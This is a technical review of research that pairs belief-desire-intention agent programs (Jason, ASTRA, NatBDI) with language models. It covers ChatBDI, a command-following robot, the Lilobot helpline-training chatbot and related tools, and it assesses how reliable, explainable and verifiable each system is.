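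Their proposal adds two labels to KQML, `AskWhy` and `TellWhy`. It assumes that the agent keeps a time-stamped record of its beliefs, the steps it carried out, and the plans it used, with actual values in place of the variables. When someone asks why the agent did something at a certain moment, the program collects the relevant factors from this record, each with a time. A factor is a goal the agent was pursuing, a condition it believed, or a preference for one plan over another. A cleaning robot that picked up garbage might answer that it believed there was garbage at its location, wanted to take it to the bin, and preferred doing so to exploring further. If the record doesn't contain the action at that moment, the correct answer is that the agent didn't do it. If a user asks why the agent did one thing rather than another, the program leaves out any factor that would have supported both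 equally.

Winikoff and colleagues present a working Prolog prototype, which shows that the method is feasible. The explanations are only as complete as the record; for instance, the program ignores an agent's internal actions if nobody has modelled their conditions and effects. Still, a user who received a `TellWhy` message would have an answer about the right event.

Most users would want that answer in English, but nobody on the team has reported measuring whether the sentences ChatBDI generates are faithful to the messages and plans they come from. The experiment covers only the other direction, from English to KQML. *Raise BDI Agents, First Steps* (Gatti, 2026), a summary of Gatti's doctoral research, also lists an evaluation of only that direction. The evidence for the generated prose consists of screenshots from a few runs.

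The claim about transparency depends heavily on the accuracy of the model's descriptions. If the model drops a "not" while describing a plan's context, a user who can't read AgentSpeak has no way to notice. The descriptions would not be hard to test. People who know AgentSpeak could compare a few hundred of them with the original plans and messages, and mark anything missing, added or reversed.

There is a better case for using the chat to monitor the agents' messages to each other, which developers can read as ordinary sentences while the program runs. The messages concern real events, so developers learn what happened and not just what could happen. Gatti and colleagues say this makes debugging more intuitive than Jason's existing Sniffer tool does. They may well be right, but they did not have any developers try both.

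### Stated limits and use in VEsNA

Security is the limitation the team stresses most. Chattification requires every agent to accept new plans from another agent at runtime and to share its beliefs and its whole plan library. The team finds this acceptable for open-source systems but expects more sensitive ones to need access control. They also write in the abstract that a system's owners should approve the process before deployment. The team plans to develop protocols that limit the language model to authorised agents and selected content.

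The team also has no formal semantics yet for the two procedures that carry messages between users and agents, though they list this as a goal. Without one, the messages a given sentence may produce are not exactly defined, so a checker would have little basis for ruling any of them out. They also don't expect to move ChatBDI to other agent languages soon, because the design depends on features of Jason.

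ChatBDI has since become the chat component of VEsNA, a toolkit that gives Jason agents bodies in three-dimensional game worlds. VEsNA runs an agent's plans in Jason and its body in a game engine such as Godot. Gatti describes the translation in much the same terms as the 2025 papers did, and says that the toolkit still needs stabilising before outsiders can use it reliably. In *VEsNA-Pro*, Gatti, Casale and colleagues (2026) asked more than 90 people to judge the personalities of VEsNA agents from their conversations, but they state that they did not use ChatBDI in that work.

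The same study introduces a feature that would make descriptions of plans less informative. Its agents have personality traits and changing moods, and when several plans apply, the interpreter picks the one that fits the agent best. In one example, a colleague asks an agent why it is in the office before seven in the morning. Two plans have the same trigger and context, but one suits a conscientious, slightly anxious agent and the other suits an outgoing, careless one. Carrying out a plan can also change the agent's mood and so affect later choices. ChatBDI would describe both plans to a user who asked how such an agent handles the question. To find out why the agent gave a particular answer, the user would also need to know its mood at the time.

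## A robot that turns spoken commands into BDI goals

*Integrating belief-desire-intention agents with large language models* (2025), by Laurent Frering, Gerald Steinbauer-Wagner and Andreas Holzinger, describes a system in which OpenAI's GPT-4o interprets commands in ordinary language and a Jason agent selects the plans for carrying them out. The language model does much less here than in ChatBDI, whose developers want it to translate any sentence for any Jason agent. In their abstract on ChatBDI, Gatti and colleagues called Frering and colleagues' work the closest to their own, and wrote that nobody else had combined Jason with a language model.

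Gatti and colleagues describe the robot's design while comparing it with ChatBDI, and Agiollo and Omicini cover it briefly in their survey. Neither account includes test results or mentions a proof about the agent program. Frering and colleagues may have either, but from these two accounts we can draw conclusions only about the design, not about how well the robot performs.

### From a command to a goal

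According to Gatti and colleagues, GPT-4o receives a prompt written for the robot's domain, and the system interprets only one command, `goto(X, Y)`, whose arguments are presumably coordinates. If a user says "go to the workbench" and the workbench is at (4, 7), the correct translation would be `goto(4, 7)`.

The translated command becomes a goal. According to Agiollo and Omicini, the agent then finds a plan by purely symbolic processing. The language model doesn't improve the plan, propose its own goals based on the agent's beliefs, or learn from the robot's experience while the system runs.

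A plan for such a robot might look like this (the example is only an illustration):

`+!goto(X, Y) : free(X, Y) <- drive(X, Y)`

With this plan, the robot drives to a position only if it believes the position is free. Jason's ordinary rules would catch some of GPT-4o's mistakes. If the model returned `goto(workbench)`, the plan would not be relevant, because the goal would have one argument and the plan's trigger has two. If it returned `goto(4, 700)` and the robot had no belief that the position was free, the plan would be relevant but not applicable. In both cases Jason would treat the goal as failed, and the programmer could add a plan that handles the failure, for instance by asking the user to repeat the command. If the model returned a sentence with no command in it, the code that connects GPT-4o to Jason would have to reject the output before it reached the agent.

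None of this would catch a valid command for the wrong place. If GPT-4o confused the workbench with the door and returned `goto(1, 2)`, and the space by the door was free, the robot would drive to the door. The agent could not detect the mistake because it has only the translated goal, which is valid.

The plan's context is also a weak test of whether the robot can complete the trip, since someone may block the corridor a minute after the robot sets off. Agiollo and Omicini consider it crucial for BDI agents in the real world to check whether a goal is achievable, but note that such checks are often cumbersome because they require predicting how the surroundings will change. They suggest that learned models could help by filtering out unfeasible goals in advance, but do not say that the robot has such a filter.

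The two accounts differ on the form of the goal. In their table, Agiollo and Omicini classify the robot's goals as "language", although their text allows for "textual or symbolic form". Gatti and colleagues describe a fixed command with two arguments, which is more specific and fits better with the claim that plan selection is symbolic. The difference affects verification because a checker can go through a finite list of `goto` commands but has no comparable way to cover every sentence that GPT-4o might write.

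### What "reliable", "explainable" and "verifiable" describe

The full title of the robot paper ends with "reliable human-robot interaction and explainable Artificial Intelligence", so "reliable" describes the interaction, which includes the translation of commands into goals as well as the agent program. A robot that always follows its plans correctly but often misunderstands its user would not be reliable in this sense. Trials would therefore have to test the translation as well as the driving, and include commands that the robot should refuse, such as a request to fetch something when it can only drive.

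Gatti and colleagues write that the system uses BDI agents for "verifiable reasoning", whereas their earlier abstract mentioned only BDI reasoning. The later phrase means that the agent's reasoning can be verified, not that anyone has verified it, and Gatti and colleagues name no property, formula or model checker. The claim covers only the reasoning that happens after GPT-4o has produced a command.

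The claim is plausible for this part of the system, and having only one command helps. Suppose the robot moves on a ten-by-ten grid and the connecting code accepts only commands for positions on the grid. GPT-4o can then give the agent only 100 different goals. A checker could assume that any of the 100 commands may arrive at any time, much as Dennis and colleagues did with the sensor inputs of their search robot. If the checker then proved that the robot adopts the driving plan only when it believes the destination is free, the proof would hold however badly GPT-4o translated the user's request, but it would not show that the robot goes where the user wants.

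If a second command arrives while the robot is still driving, Jason by default creates a second intention alongside the first, and the robot may alternate between heading to one place and heading to the other. The programmer would have to decide whether a new command replaces the old one, and the checker would have to cover commands that arrive mid-trip. If `goto` is the only command, the user also can't cancel a trip by voice, except perhaps by sending the robot somewhere else.

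The description of the robot as "explainable" has less support. Agiollo and Omicini discuss the robot and ChatBDI together and write that people can get explanations of the agents' actions through "chattification". That is the ChatBDI team's term, so this part of the description may apply only to ChatBDI. Gatti and colleagues do not describe the robot giving any explanations.

The design makes one useful kind of explanation easy. A log of the agent's goals and plans could show that the robot drove to (1, 2) because it had received `goto(1, 2)` and believed the position was free. That would explain very little to a user who had asked for the workbench. The log would also need the user's original sentence and GPT-4o's translation of it to show that the mistake happened before the agent began to reason, although it still wouldn't explain why GPT-4o chose the door.

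### The ChatBDI team's criticisms

Gatti and colleagues criticise the robot system for handling only one command, depending on domain-specific prompts, working only in a closed system (one whose agents are all fixed in advance), and not making its code available. They present ChatBDI as better on all four points.

Most of these criticisms concern generality, but some of the criticized restrictions probably make the robot more predictable. Connecting code that accepts only `goto` could reject every wrong predicate, which ChatBDI's language model sometimes produces. A prompt written for one domain can list the places the robot knows and the names people use for them, and developers can test it on the sentences they expect. A checker for a closed system also doesn't have to allow for unknown agents that join later and send messages. A company that needs a robot to drive between six workstations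 might reasonably prefer the narrower design.

The restrictions make the robot harder to extend. To add a command such as `pickup(X)`, a developer would have to extend the prompt and write new plans, and GPT-4o would have to tell the two commands apart. A request like "get the box from the workbench" would require both commands in the right order. The design, as Gatti and colleagues describe it, doesn't rule out such extensions, but good results with `goto` would be weak evidence of how well the translation would work with twenty commands.

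Agiollo and Omicini's survey independently supports the criticism about code, since it lists no public implementation for the robot but links to one for ChatBDI. They found public code for 38 of the 98 works they surveyed, and 31 of those 38 were built on language models, so similar projects fairly often release their code. Gatti and colleagues had called the system "closed-source" in their abstract, which suggests a decision to keep the code private. The later wording, that no code is available, is safer.

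Missing code is the most serious of the four problems for a claim about verifiable reasoning. Other researchers can try similar commands on GPT-4o, but without the agent program they can't see the contexts of the robot's plans or run a model checker on them. They would also need the connecting code to find out whether anything other than a well-formed `goto` command can reach the agent.

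## A simulated child for training helpline counsellors

New counsellors at De Kindertelefoon, the Dutch children's helpline, practise by role-play, with one of them playing a child. This takes a lot of time, and in 2023 the helpline trained more than 340 new volunteers. Lilobot, a chatbot with a BDI model inside, can play the child instead. Its usual character is a nine-year-old with bullies at school. Al Owayyed, Denga and Brinkman (2025), in *Controlled Yet Natural*, added a language model to Lilobot. The model both classifies what the trainee types and writes what the child replies, while rules in between keep track of the child's state of mind. (They describe Frering and colleagues' robot as similar in this respect, with its model also writing explanations of the robot's behaviour from the BDI agent's state.)

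### The child's beliefs and goals

Many of the child's beliefs are about the counsellor, for instance that the counsellor is trustworthy. Each belief has a numerical value, whereas a Jason agent normally either has a belief or lacks it. In an example from *Combining LLMs with BDI Systems for Training Children's Helpline Counsellors* (Denga, 2025), the master's thesis behind the paper, an empathetic message adds 0.1 to the belief that the counsellor understands the child. The beliefs determine which desire is active, such as wanting the counsellor to call the school, and the agent then picks a reply that suits that desire.

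The rules also encode the five-phase conversation that De Kindertelefoon teaches: build rapport, clarify the child's story, set a goal, work towards it, and wrap up. A trainee who proposes a solution before showing any empathy makes no progress, and the simulated child may leave the chat.

The original Lilobot used the chatbot software Rasa to recognise messages and answered with prewritten replies. Counsellors who tried it found it useful for training, but it misunderstood complicated sentences and repeated itself. A language model could plausibly fix both problems. Denga also tested whether GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 or Mistral could update Lilobot's beliefs. All three did badly, either breaking the update rules or making up new belief values, so Denga kept the rule-based updates.

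### One message through the system

Suppose the trainee types "How does that make you feel?"

1. The program compares the message with over 2,000 example sentences and retrieves the closest ones. Each example has a label, called an intent, for the kind of message it is. (These intents are unrelated to the agent's intentions.)
2. The language model receives the message and the retrieved examples, and returns the best intent or "unknown". Here it returns `request_unknown_feeling`.
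3. The rules raise the child's belief that the trainee is trustworthy and look up four prewritten replies. One of them is "It makes me sad... I really don't know what to do."
4. The original Lilobot would send one of the four at random. In the new version, the language model receives all four, along with the trainee's message, a description of the character and the child's current goal. It writes a new reply in a similar tone and structure.
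5. The program sends this reply to the trainee.

If the model returns "unknown" at step 2, a component called the bypass has the language model write an answer from a similar prompt without the four examples. When asked about the weather, for instance, the child replied that it didn't care about it and just wanted the bullying to stop. The original Lilobot would instead fall back on a stock sentence for the active desire, such as "I want you to call my school."

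The rules respond only to the intents they were written for, so a message that goes to the bypass does not change the child's beliefs. If a trainee wrote something unkind that fit no intent, the child's trust would not fall.

### Four coders rate the model's output

The team first tested the components separately, with four coders (a medical student, a computer science graduate and two master's students in computer science). The intent recognition test used 12 messages containing 14 intents in total, from a list of 38. The language model found all 14, Rasa found 12, and the median coder found 13. The team's statistical model gave a probability of 0.87 that the language model was "non-inferior", meaning at most negligibly worse than the original.

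All 12 messages had at least one correct intent, so the test could not show whether the model returns "unknown" when it should. That answer determines whether the rules or the bypass handle a message. Denga's earlier trials included only two messages without an intent, far too few to settle the question. With the best prompt, Llama 3 and Mistral flagged both, but GPT-4o mini flagged neither with any of the three prompts.

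The coders also rated 24 replies from 1 to 7 without knowing their source. Eight were prewritten, eight came from the language model with examples to imitate, and eight came from the bypass. The coders rated the replies on five statements, such as whether the reply was in coherent English, answered the previous message, and made sense in a conversation about bullying. The generated replies averaged 6.30 and the prewritten ones 6.28. The probability of non-inferiority was 0.70, which leaves a 30% chance that the generated replies were worse by more than the negligible margin.

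The figure of 6.30 combines replies written with examples, which average 6.50 in Denga's tables, and bypass replies, which average 6.11. The bypass therefore did slightly worse than the prewritten text. Two of the eight bypass replies scored below the midpoint of 4 for fitting the bullying context, although the coders thought both answered the trainee's message well (6.25). The trainee's messages may have been off-topic, in which case a real child might have answered similarly. But one would also expect such replies from a model with no examples to keep it in the scenario.

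### 37 people try both versions

For the main experiment, the team recruited people online who had at least a bachelor's degree, so that they would resemble new helpline volunteers. The team invited 55 people and kept 37, excluding most of the others because they did not finish. Each participant watched a short video about the five phases and then counselled two virtual children for 15 minutes each, one with the language model and one without, in random order. After each chat, they filled in a standard questionnaire about artificial agents, with answers from −3 to +3.

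| Measure | With language model | Rules only | Probability that the language model version is better | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like behaviour | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.975 | 0.002 to 0.816 |
| Natural behaviour | 0.14 | −0.19 | 0.905 | −0.161 to 0.771 |
| Engagement | 2.01 | 1.84 | 0.845 | −0.149 to 0.465 |
| Attitude | 0.86 | 0.13 | 0.988 | 0.083 to 1.266 |
| Overall experience | 0.46 | −0.02 | 0.991 | 0.075 to 0.807 |

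The first two rows together measure believability. The probabilities are posterior probabilities, meaning how likely a statement is given the data, starting here from almost no assumptions about the answer. For engagement, 0.845 means there is an 84.5% chance that people like these participants would, on average, rate the language model version as more engaging, not that 84.5% of people found it more engaging.

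With 95% probability, the average difference in engagement lies between 0.149 points in favour of the old version and 0.465 points in favour of the new one. So the language model probably helped a little, but it may have made no difference or done slight harm. Under the guidelines the team followed, the probability that it helped is "only a casual bet". Both versions scored near 2 out of a possible 3, which left little room for improvement. Al Owayyed and colleagues suggest that helping a child in distress is engaging in itself.

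The paper reports "credible support" for greater believability and a more positive attitude, and "some support" for engagement. The team had preregistered a conventional significance test with a cut-off of p < 0.05, but put its results in a footnote. Human-like behaviour (p = 0.04) and attitude (p = 0.02) met the cut-off, while natural behaviour (p = 0.18) and engagement (p = 0.29) did not. Denga applied the preregistered test to the same data and concluded that there was partial support for the believability hypothesis and none for the engagement hypothesis. The two analyses differ mainly in wording, and Denga's seems safer because even the interval for human-like behaviour only just excludes zero.

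Twenty-six of the 37 said they preferred the child with the language model. The order seems to have mattered somewhat, since 15 of 19 preferred it when it came second and 11 of 18 when it came first.

Two practical details affect the comparison in opposite directions. The server was too small for Llama 3, so participants talked to the lighter Llama 3.2, which had done worse in the team's own tests. A better model might have widened the gap. The language model also needed 15 to 25 seconds per reply, and the team slowed the rule-based version to match. This isolates the effect of the content but removes the speed advantage the rule-based version would have in ordinary use. Participants complained about slow replies from both versions.

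### What "controlled" means here

Al Owayyed and colleagues present the design as a direction for "more flexible but controlled training systems", and conclude that it "maintained pedagogical control over the conversational structure". The control consists of rules for the child's beliefs and desires, plus a prompt that gives the language model the current goal and four examples. Given an intent, the rules determine the child's state, but the prompt does not guarantee that the model will write a suitable reply.

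Neither of the paper's two studies measured how well this works. The first came closest, since one of its aims was to find out whether replies suited the child's state. But none of its five rating statements mentions the child's beliefs or goal, so a reply could score 7 on all of them while contradicting that goal.

In the second study, the team did not analyse how many messages went to the bypass. In the doctoral dissertation *Interactive Simulation-Based Learning Tools for Training Children’s Helpline Counsellors*, Al Owayyed (2026) acknowledges that if the bypass had handled everything, the gain in believability could have come from a language model working without the rules. The dissertation adds a third study, in which three experts from De Kindertelefoon and a suicide prevention helpline tried the system. The bypass answered 5 of their 78 messages, and Al Owayyed infers that the BDI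 model still controls most of the decision-making. That inference is fair for the child's beliefs and desires, but in the other 73 cases the language model still chose the intent and worded the reply.

The best evidence that the rules make a difference comes from the same experts, who compared a script from this system with one from GPT-4o, which had only a prompt telling it to play a child contacting a helpline. GPT-4o's child opened up almost at once. The BDI child held back until the counsellor had earned its trust, and the experts considered building trust an important skill to practise. They also said that trainees learn little from varied wording alone and need varied challenges. In this system, the rules supply most of the challenges, and the language model supplies most of the variety in wording. However, these are three people's impressions of one script from each system, and a better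 prompt might have made GPT-4o's child more reluctant to open up.

The believability ratings don't show whether the replies matched the child's beliefs and active desire, because participants never saw either. The rules-only version, which sends only prewritten sentences chosen by the rules, is the more tightly controlled of the two, but it got lower ratings. A language model that ignored the rules completely might be rated even higher.

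Correctness for a training system could mean that the child opens up only when the trainee has earned the child's trust, or that trainees become better counsellors. The experiment tested neither. Al Owayyed reports a randomised trial with 346 people in which practice with a simulated child improved learning outcomes, but that trial used the rule-based version. The team doesn't claim to have verified the system, and ratings of a few 15-minute chats couldn't support such a claim, because verification would have to cover every possible conversation.

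A reply that doesn't match the child's state would also be hard to notice. The program sends the model's text straight to the trainee, and the published design has no step that compares it with the active desire. Suppose the child wants the counsellor to call the school, and the model writes "please don't tell anyone at school." The rules continue as if the child still wanted the call, and the next reply may well ask for it. An attentive trainee would see the contradiction but might attribute it to the character. One of the experts remarked that real children say strange things too, which partly excused the system's odd behaviour.

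A fairly simple test could check whether the replies fit the child's active desire. For each turn, the program could record the trainee's message, the intent, the child's beliefs and active desire, the four examples and the final reply. People who know the scenario could then mark the replies that conflict with the desire, separately for ordinary and bypass replies. The code is public, so another group could do this.

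The test matters more now that the system gives feedback about the child's thinking, generated from the BDI model. The experts used a version with this feedback and liked it. If the language model's reply doesn't match the BDI model's state, the feedback will describe what the child wants according to the rules, and the trainee will learn the wrong lesson about the child in the chat.

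## ASTRA: agent programs that call a language model as a library

The library astra-langchain4j lets the programmer choose the language model's role, which is fixed in ChatBDI, the command-taking robot and Lilobot. A program in ASTRA, a BDI language from University College Dublin, can use the library to send text to a language model from any step of a plan and use the reply in later steps. *astra-langchain4j* (Collier, Beaumont and Ciortea, 2026) describes the library and three example programs. One of the programs played tic-tac-toe and repeatedly lost to an opponent with no strategy.

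ASTRA is a variant of AgentSpeak that looks like Java. Collier, Russell and Lillis presented it in *Reflecting on Agent Programming with AgentSpeak(L)* (2015) as a bridge between agent programming and mainstream software engineering. According to ASTRA's guide, the language has if statements, while loops and local variables. The guide also describes it as strongly typed, so the compiler checks that a variable declared as a number never receives text. Programmers extend ASTRA with modules, which are Java classes that can supply new actions, sensors or conditions for plan contexts. The language model library is a set of these modules, and calling a model is an action like printing a line.

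### A model call inside a plan

Suppose the delivery robot has to read the room from a parcel's label. An ASTRA plan for this might look as follows (the robot's action and beliefs are made up):

```
plan +!deliver(string item) : available(item) & label(item, string text) {
    model.chat("Which room is this parcel for? Reply with the room only. " + text, string place);
    robot.carry(item, place);
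}
```

The trigger and context work as they do in AgentSpeak. Once the interpreter has selected the plan, the first step sends the label's text to the language model and stores the reply in the variable `place`. In the second step, the robot carries the parcel there. The model's reply determines the destination but doesn't affect whether the robot sets out.

The compiler guarantees only that `place` is a piece of text. "Room 12" is text, and so is a paragraph of apology. A programmer who wants a stronger guarantee can replace the last step:

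```
if (room(place)) { robot.carry(item, place); }
else { !ask_sender(item); }
```

The robot now carries the parcel only if its belief base lists the reply as a room. Otherwise, it adopts the goal of asking the sender. This check would still accept the wrong room if the belief base lists it. With or without the check, the program is ordinary ASTRA, and the library doesn't require the check.

### Prompts, replies and BeliefRAG

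The library connects to OpenAI's models and Google's Gemini, and provides templates for writing prompts and reading replies. A prompt template is text with gaps, such as `Why did the ${animal} cross the road?`. The program fills the gap ("hedgehog" in the paper's example) and sends the result to the model.

A response template does the reverse. In another example, the program asks the model whether it is happy and tells it to answer YES or NO in the form `**Result <answer>**`. The program then matches the reply against `**Result ${answer}**` and extracts the word in the gap. The paper does not explain what happens if the reply doesn't fit the template, and none of the published code checks for this. A reply such as `**Result PERHAPS**` would fit the template but still be unusable.

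BeliefRAG adds some of the agent's beliefs to a prompt. The name refers to retrieval-augmented generation, which means looking up relevant material and giving it to a language model along with the question. The programmer specifies a pattern for the beliefs to look up and a phrase for expressing each one. In the paper's example, an agent has the beliefs `food("nuts")`, `food("apples")` and `food("oranges")`. The prompt begins "Which of the following are fruits?", the pattern is `food(string A)`, and the phrase is `${A}`. When the program sends the prompt, the module finds all three beliefs and adds nuts, apples and oranges to the question.

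BeliefRAG selects beliefs with the agent's ordinary belief queries, whereas ChatBDI searches for the nearest literal. A developer using BeliefRAG can therefore work out from the belief base exactly which beliefs the prompt will contain. The programmer also writes the phrases, so no model can drop a "not" when turning beliefs into text. However, a relevant belief never reaches the model if nobody wrote a pattern for it.

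### The travel planner

The travel planner copies an example from AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for groups of language-model agents. Four ASTRA agents each send GPT-4o different instructions. One drafts a trip, one suggests local activities, one gives language tips, and one combines everything into a final plan. A fifth agent, the orchestrator, sends the request "Plan a 3 day trip to Nepal" to each of them in turn. It waits for each reply and is supposed to add it to the text the next agent receives.

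GPT-4o writes the whole itinerary, while the ASTRA rules determine which agent goes next and when to stop. The final agent's instructions allow the model to write TERMINATE when the plan is complete, but no rule in the published code checks for that word, and the loop ends after the fourth agent regardless.

The rules don't check the content of the replies either. If GPT-4o invents a bus route in the first draft, the route becomes part of the conversation and may well end up in the final plan. A missing reply would be more noticeable, because the orchestrator would presumably keep waiting for it. Each agent agrees to its task before it calls the model, and the published sketch has no rule for a failed call.

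The sketch also seems to contain an error in its rules. After each reply, the orchestrator adds the original request to the text, although according to the paper it should add the reply. If the program ran as printed, the final agent would receive several copies of the request for a trip to Nepal and no suggestions to combine. GPT-4o would probably still write a plausible itinerary, so a user might not notice. The full program may not have this error, but the example shows why readable rules are useful. Anyone who knows a little programming can find the mistake in a loop of about eight lines, but reading the code would not reveal why GPT-4o invented a bus route.

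### Tic-tac-toe

In the tic-tac-toe example, two ASTRA agents play each other through a web server. Both run the same code for taking turns and storing the board as a belief, but each has its own plan for choosing a cell. The baseline player has no language model and marks the first empty cell it finds, searching row by row.

The baseline is easy to beat. If it starts in the top left corner and its opponent takes the centre, the baseline plays top middle, and the opponent blocks the row at top right. The baseline then plays middle left, which threatens the left column. The opponent blocks at bottom left, which completes a diagonal and wins the game.

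The language-model player sends the model the board as structured data and asks it to reply with the best move in the form `**Play X at <X>, <Y>**`. The player's plan converts the two values into a row and a column. With GPT-4o mini, the player consistently lost to the baseline and sometimes picked an occupied cell. It did no better with Gemini 1.5 Flash.

The published plan passes on the model's choice without checking that the cell is empty, although the baseline player does check. The paper does not describe how the server handles an illegal move. Adding the check would take only a few lines, but it would not stop the model from choosing legal but bad moves.

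Collier and colleagues accept that their prompt may be partly to blame. One possible problem is that it doesn't specify whether the row or the column comes first, or whether to count from 0 or 1. The program puts the row first and counts from 0, so a model that counted from 1 would write "2, 2" for the centre and get the bottom right corner. The board data may have made the numbering clear, in which case this wouldn't have mattered.

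The team tried two more elaborate players:

- The reflective player asked the model for a move and then asked whether the move was good. If the answer was no, it asked for another move and listed the ones already rejected. The model sometimes rejected a move that would have blocked the opponent from winning. At times it rejected every available move, and the program got stuck in a loop.
- The defensive player first asked the model "Can I lose the game?" If the answer was exactly `YES`, the program asked for a move that would avoid losing, and otherwise it asked for a move in general terms. This player beat the baseline consistently for a while, but when the team ran the same code on a later day, it started losing again.

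The loop is the more serious failure for verification, because the model's answers determined whether the agent ever moved. Using the baseline's choice after three failed attempts would have guaranteed a move. The defensive player's results are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't report how many games it played. The question this player asks the model is also ambiguous, since a player can lose from an empty board.

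*Who is a Better Player* (2025) includes two sample games in which GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash showed similar weaknesses, missing good attacking and defensive moves. Models that reason at length before they answer can do much better. *TTT-Bench* (2025) tests such models on four games similar to tic-tac-toe. In one game, the reasoning model QwQ-32B correctly answered 98% of the questions about winning moves and 96% of those about blocking moves. In another, it scored only 37% on forks (moves that create two threats at once).

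### Towerworld

In Towerworld, a gripper stacks named blocks into a tower. The team first asked the model for one action at a time, as in tic-tac-toe. It sometimes picked up the right block but then struggled with the next move. Asking for the whole sequence of actions at once worked better, and the final program does this:

1. When someone adds block c to the table, a rule sets the target tower `["a", "b", "c"]`, with a at the bottom.
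2. The program builds a prompt that explains what a tower is and describes the two possible actions, picking up a block and putting it down. BeliefRAG supplies the current positions, in sentences such as "block b is on top of a."
3. The model returns a list of actions.
4. The program carries out the actions in order. After the command to pick up block a, for example, it waits until the agent believes that the gripper is holding a.

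The language model's output therefore determines every move of the gripper, and the rules determine when the agent calls the model and how it carries out each action. The agent uses the list only for this one tower and never adds it to the plan library, whereas JaKtA agents do add the plans that a language model writes.

If the list contains an action other than the two in the prompt, no rule applies and the goal of carrying it out fails. If the gripper can't pick up a block, the expected belief never arrives, and the program waits instead of continuing. But if every action is possible and the result is the wrong tower, the program exits without comparing the tower with the target. The agent's beliefs about which block is on which would make this comparison easy.

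The program built `["a", "b", "c"]`. The team then added block d and set the target `["b", "a", "d"]`, and the model returned much the same actions as before. They stopped there, without trying problems in which blocks start stacked. The one success is weak evidence of planning, because the prompt uses the tower `["a", "b"]` as its example and the model may just have continued the alphabet.

Newer models would probably do better. According to *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro have matched LAMA, a strong conventional planning program, on standard benchmarks. The comparison comes from *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), which included Blocksworld, a block-stacking problem much like Towerworld. A better model would produce fewer wrong towers, but the program would still not detect them.

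### Lessons and claims

Collier and colleagues conclude that language models are easy to add to agent languages, and that existing agent toolkits can reproduce many of the arrangements now popular for language-model agents. They add that many of these arrangements don't need several agents. The reflective player, for example, proposes and assesses moves within a single program. The examples support these conclusions well. Other people can try the examples because the programs are public and Maven Central lists the library, *astra-langchain4j*, under the MIT licence, which allows free reuse.

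The team's conclusions about the models themselves have weaker support. They write that language models are inconsistent decision makers and seem bad at complex reasoning, and they compare their results with Apple researchers' work on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. They also call prompting "a dark art", since small changes in wording can have large effects. These claims fairly describe what happened in their examples, but they ran only a few informal experiments, with models that newer ones have since surpassed, and they don't know whether better prompts would have improved the results.

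They do not claim that their agents are correct, explainable or verifiable. They name no property they would like to prove and no tool for proving it, and they mention explainability only when describing Frering and colleagues' robot. Their stated aim is to explore what agent toolkits and language models can offer each other. A BDI program can therefore simply be a convenient way to organise calls to a language model, and combining the two need not be presented as a safety measure.

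Some of the example agents' decisions would also be hard to explain afterwards. The tic-tac-toe players keep the model's reply only in a local variable, which is gone once the plan has finished, so the programmer would have to add a log to explain a move. The travel planner stores each reply as a belief, which a developer can look up later.

### The programmer decides how much the model controls

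The documentation of LangChain4j, the underlying Java library, distinguishes workflows, in which code determines the order of steps, from agents, in which a language model's output determines each next step until the task is done. By this definition, the travel planner is a workflow, even though it consists of five ASTRA agents. A programmer could use the same library to write a loop in which the model's output determines the agent's next goal each time.

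The model can also affect plans that never call it. Suppose another plan sends the model a description of the shelf with a question about whether the parcel is there, and stores a positive answer as the belief `available(parcel)`. The delivery plan's context would then depend on the model, although the plan's text would be unchanged. To find out how much of an ASTRA program the model's replies affect, a developer has to find every call to the model and trace how the program uses each reply, including any beliefs created from it.

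## NatBDI: a language model decides which plans apply

NatBDI's beliefs and plans are English sentences. It uses a language model at only one point in the reasoning cycle, to judge whether the beliefs support each plan's context. An ASTRA programmer, by contrast, can call a language model from any step of a plan.

Ichida, Meneguzzi and Cardoso (2024) presented NatBDI in *BDI Agents in Natural Language Environments* at AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents. They wanted people who are not AI specialists to be able to program an agent, and the agent's reasons to stay readable. Ichida and Meneguzzi (2023) had already described a dialogue agent in *Modeling a Conversational Agent using BDI Framework* that first translated the user's sentences into symbolic beliefs. NatBDI drops this translation, so the risk of misreading a sentence moves from the input to the choice of plan.

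### Beliefs and plans in English

NatBDI acts in a text-only simulated world. Each turn, the simulator describes the room, the effects of the last action and the things the agent is carrying. NatBDI splits this description into sentences and stores each one as a belief. It throws away its old beliefs, because the new description is complete and old sentences might contradict it. An agent that walks out of the kitchen therefore forgets everything it saw there. The team would like to add a memory later.

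A plan has three parts, which correspond to the trigger, context and body of an AgentSpeak plan. One of the paper's examples, slightly reworded, looks like this:

```
IF your task is to fetch the metal pot
CONSIDERING you are in the kitchen
AND you see a closed cupboard
THEN:
open the cupboard,
take the metal pot
```

The capitalised keywords are fixed, and the developer can write ordinary English between them. A line in the body that begins with `PLAN TO` sets a subgoal. For instance, a plan for melting water can contain the line `PLAN TO fetch the metal pot`, and the agent then looks for a plan with that goal. Any other line in the body is a command for the simulator.

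NatBDI's plan format has no variables. The AgentSpeak trigger `+!deliver(X)` covers every item, whereas a NatBDI plan for melting water does not cover melting mercury. Lawton, Sacharny and Henderson (2026) list both this and the need for people to write the plans as limitations in *A Self-Aware BDI Agent for LLM-Driven Reasoning*. In their own agent, a language model writes plans with parameters.

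### When a plan applies

NatBDI tests a plan's context using natural language inference (NLI). An NLI model takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels their relation as entailment (the hypothesis follows from the premise), contradiction, or neutral. Entailment is looser here than in logic. In the paper's example, the premise is that several airlines in a poll saw their costs grow, and the hypothesis is that some companies in the poll reported cost increases. Most readers would accept the inference, although seeing costs grow is not quite the same as reporting the increase.

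NatBDI needs only a yes or a no, so it counts both contradiction and neutral as no. In the main experiments, the model was RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model with 355 million parameters, which its developers had trained further on the NLI dataset MultiNLI. It labels pairs of sentences and, unlike the models in ChatBDI or Lilobot, writes no text.

A plan applies if, for every sentence in its context, at least one belief entails that sentence. With B for the set of beliefs and C for the set of context sentences:

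B ⊨ C if and only if, for every c in C, there is some b in B such that nli(b, c) = yes

The program fills in a matrix with one row per context sentence and one column per belief. For the metal pot, with two beliefs, the paper gives these values:

| Context sentence | "this room is called the kitchen" | "you see a cupboard, the cupboard door is closed" |
|---|---|---|
| "you are in the kitchen" | yes | no |
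| "you see a closed cupboard" | no | yes |

Each row contains at least one yes, so the plan applies. If the second belief had been about an open cupboard, the second row should have contained two noes, and the plan would not have applied.

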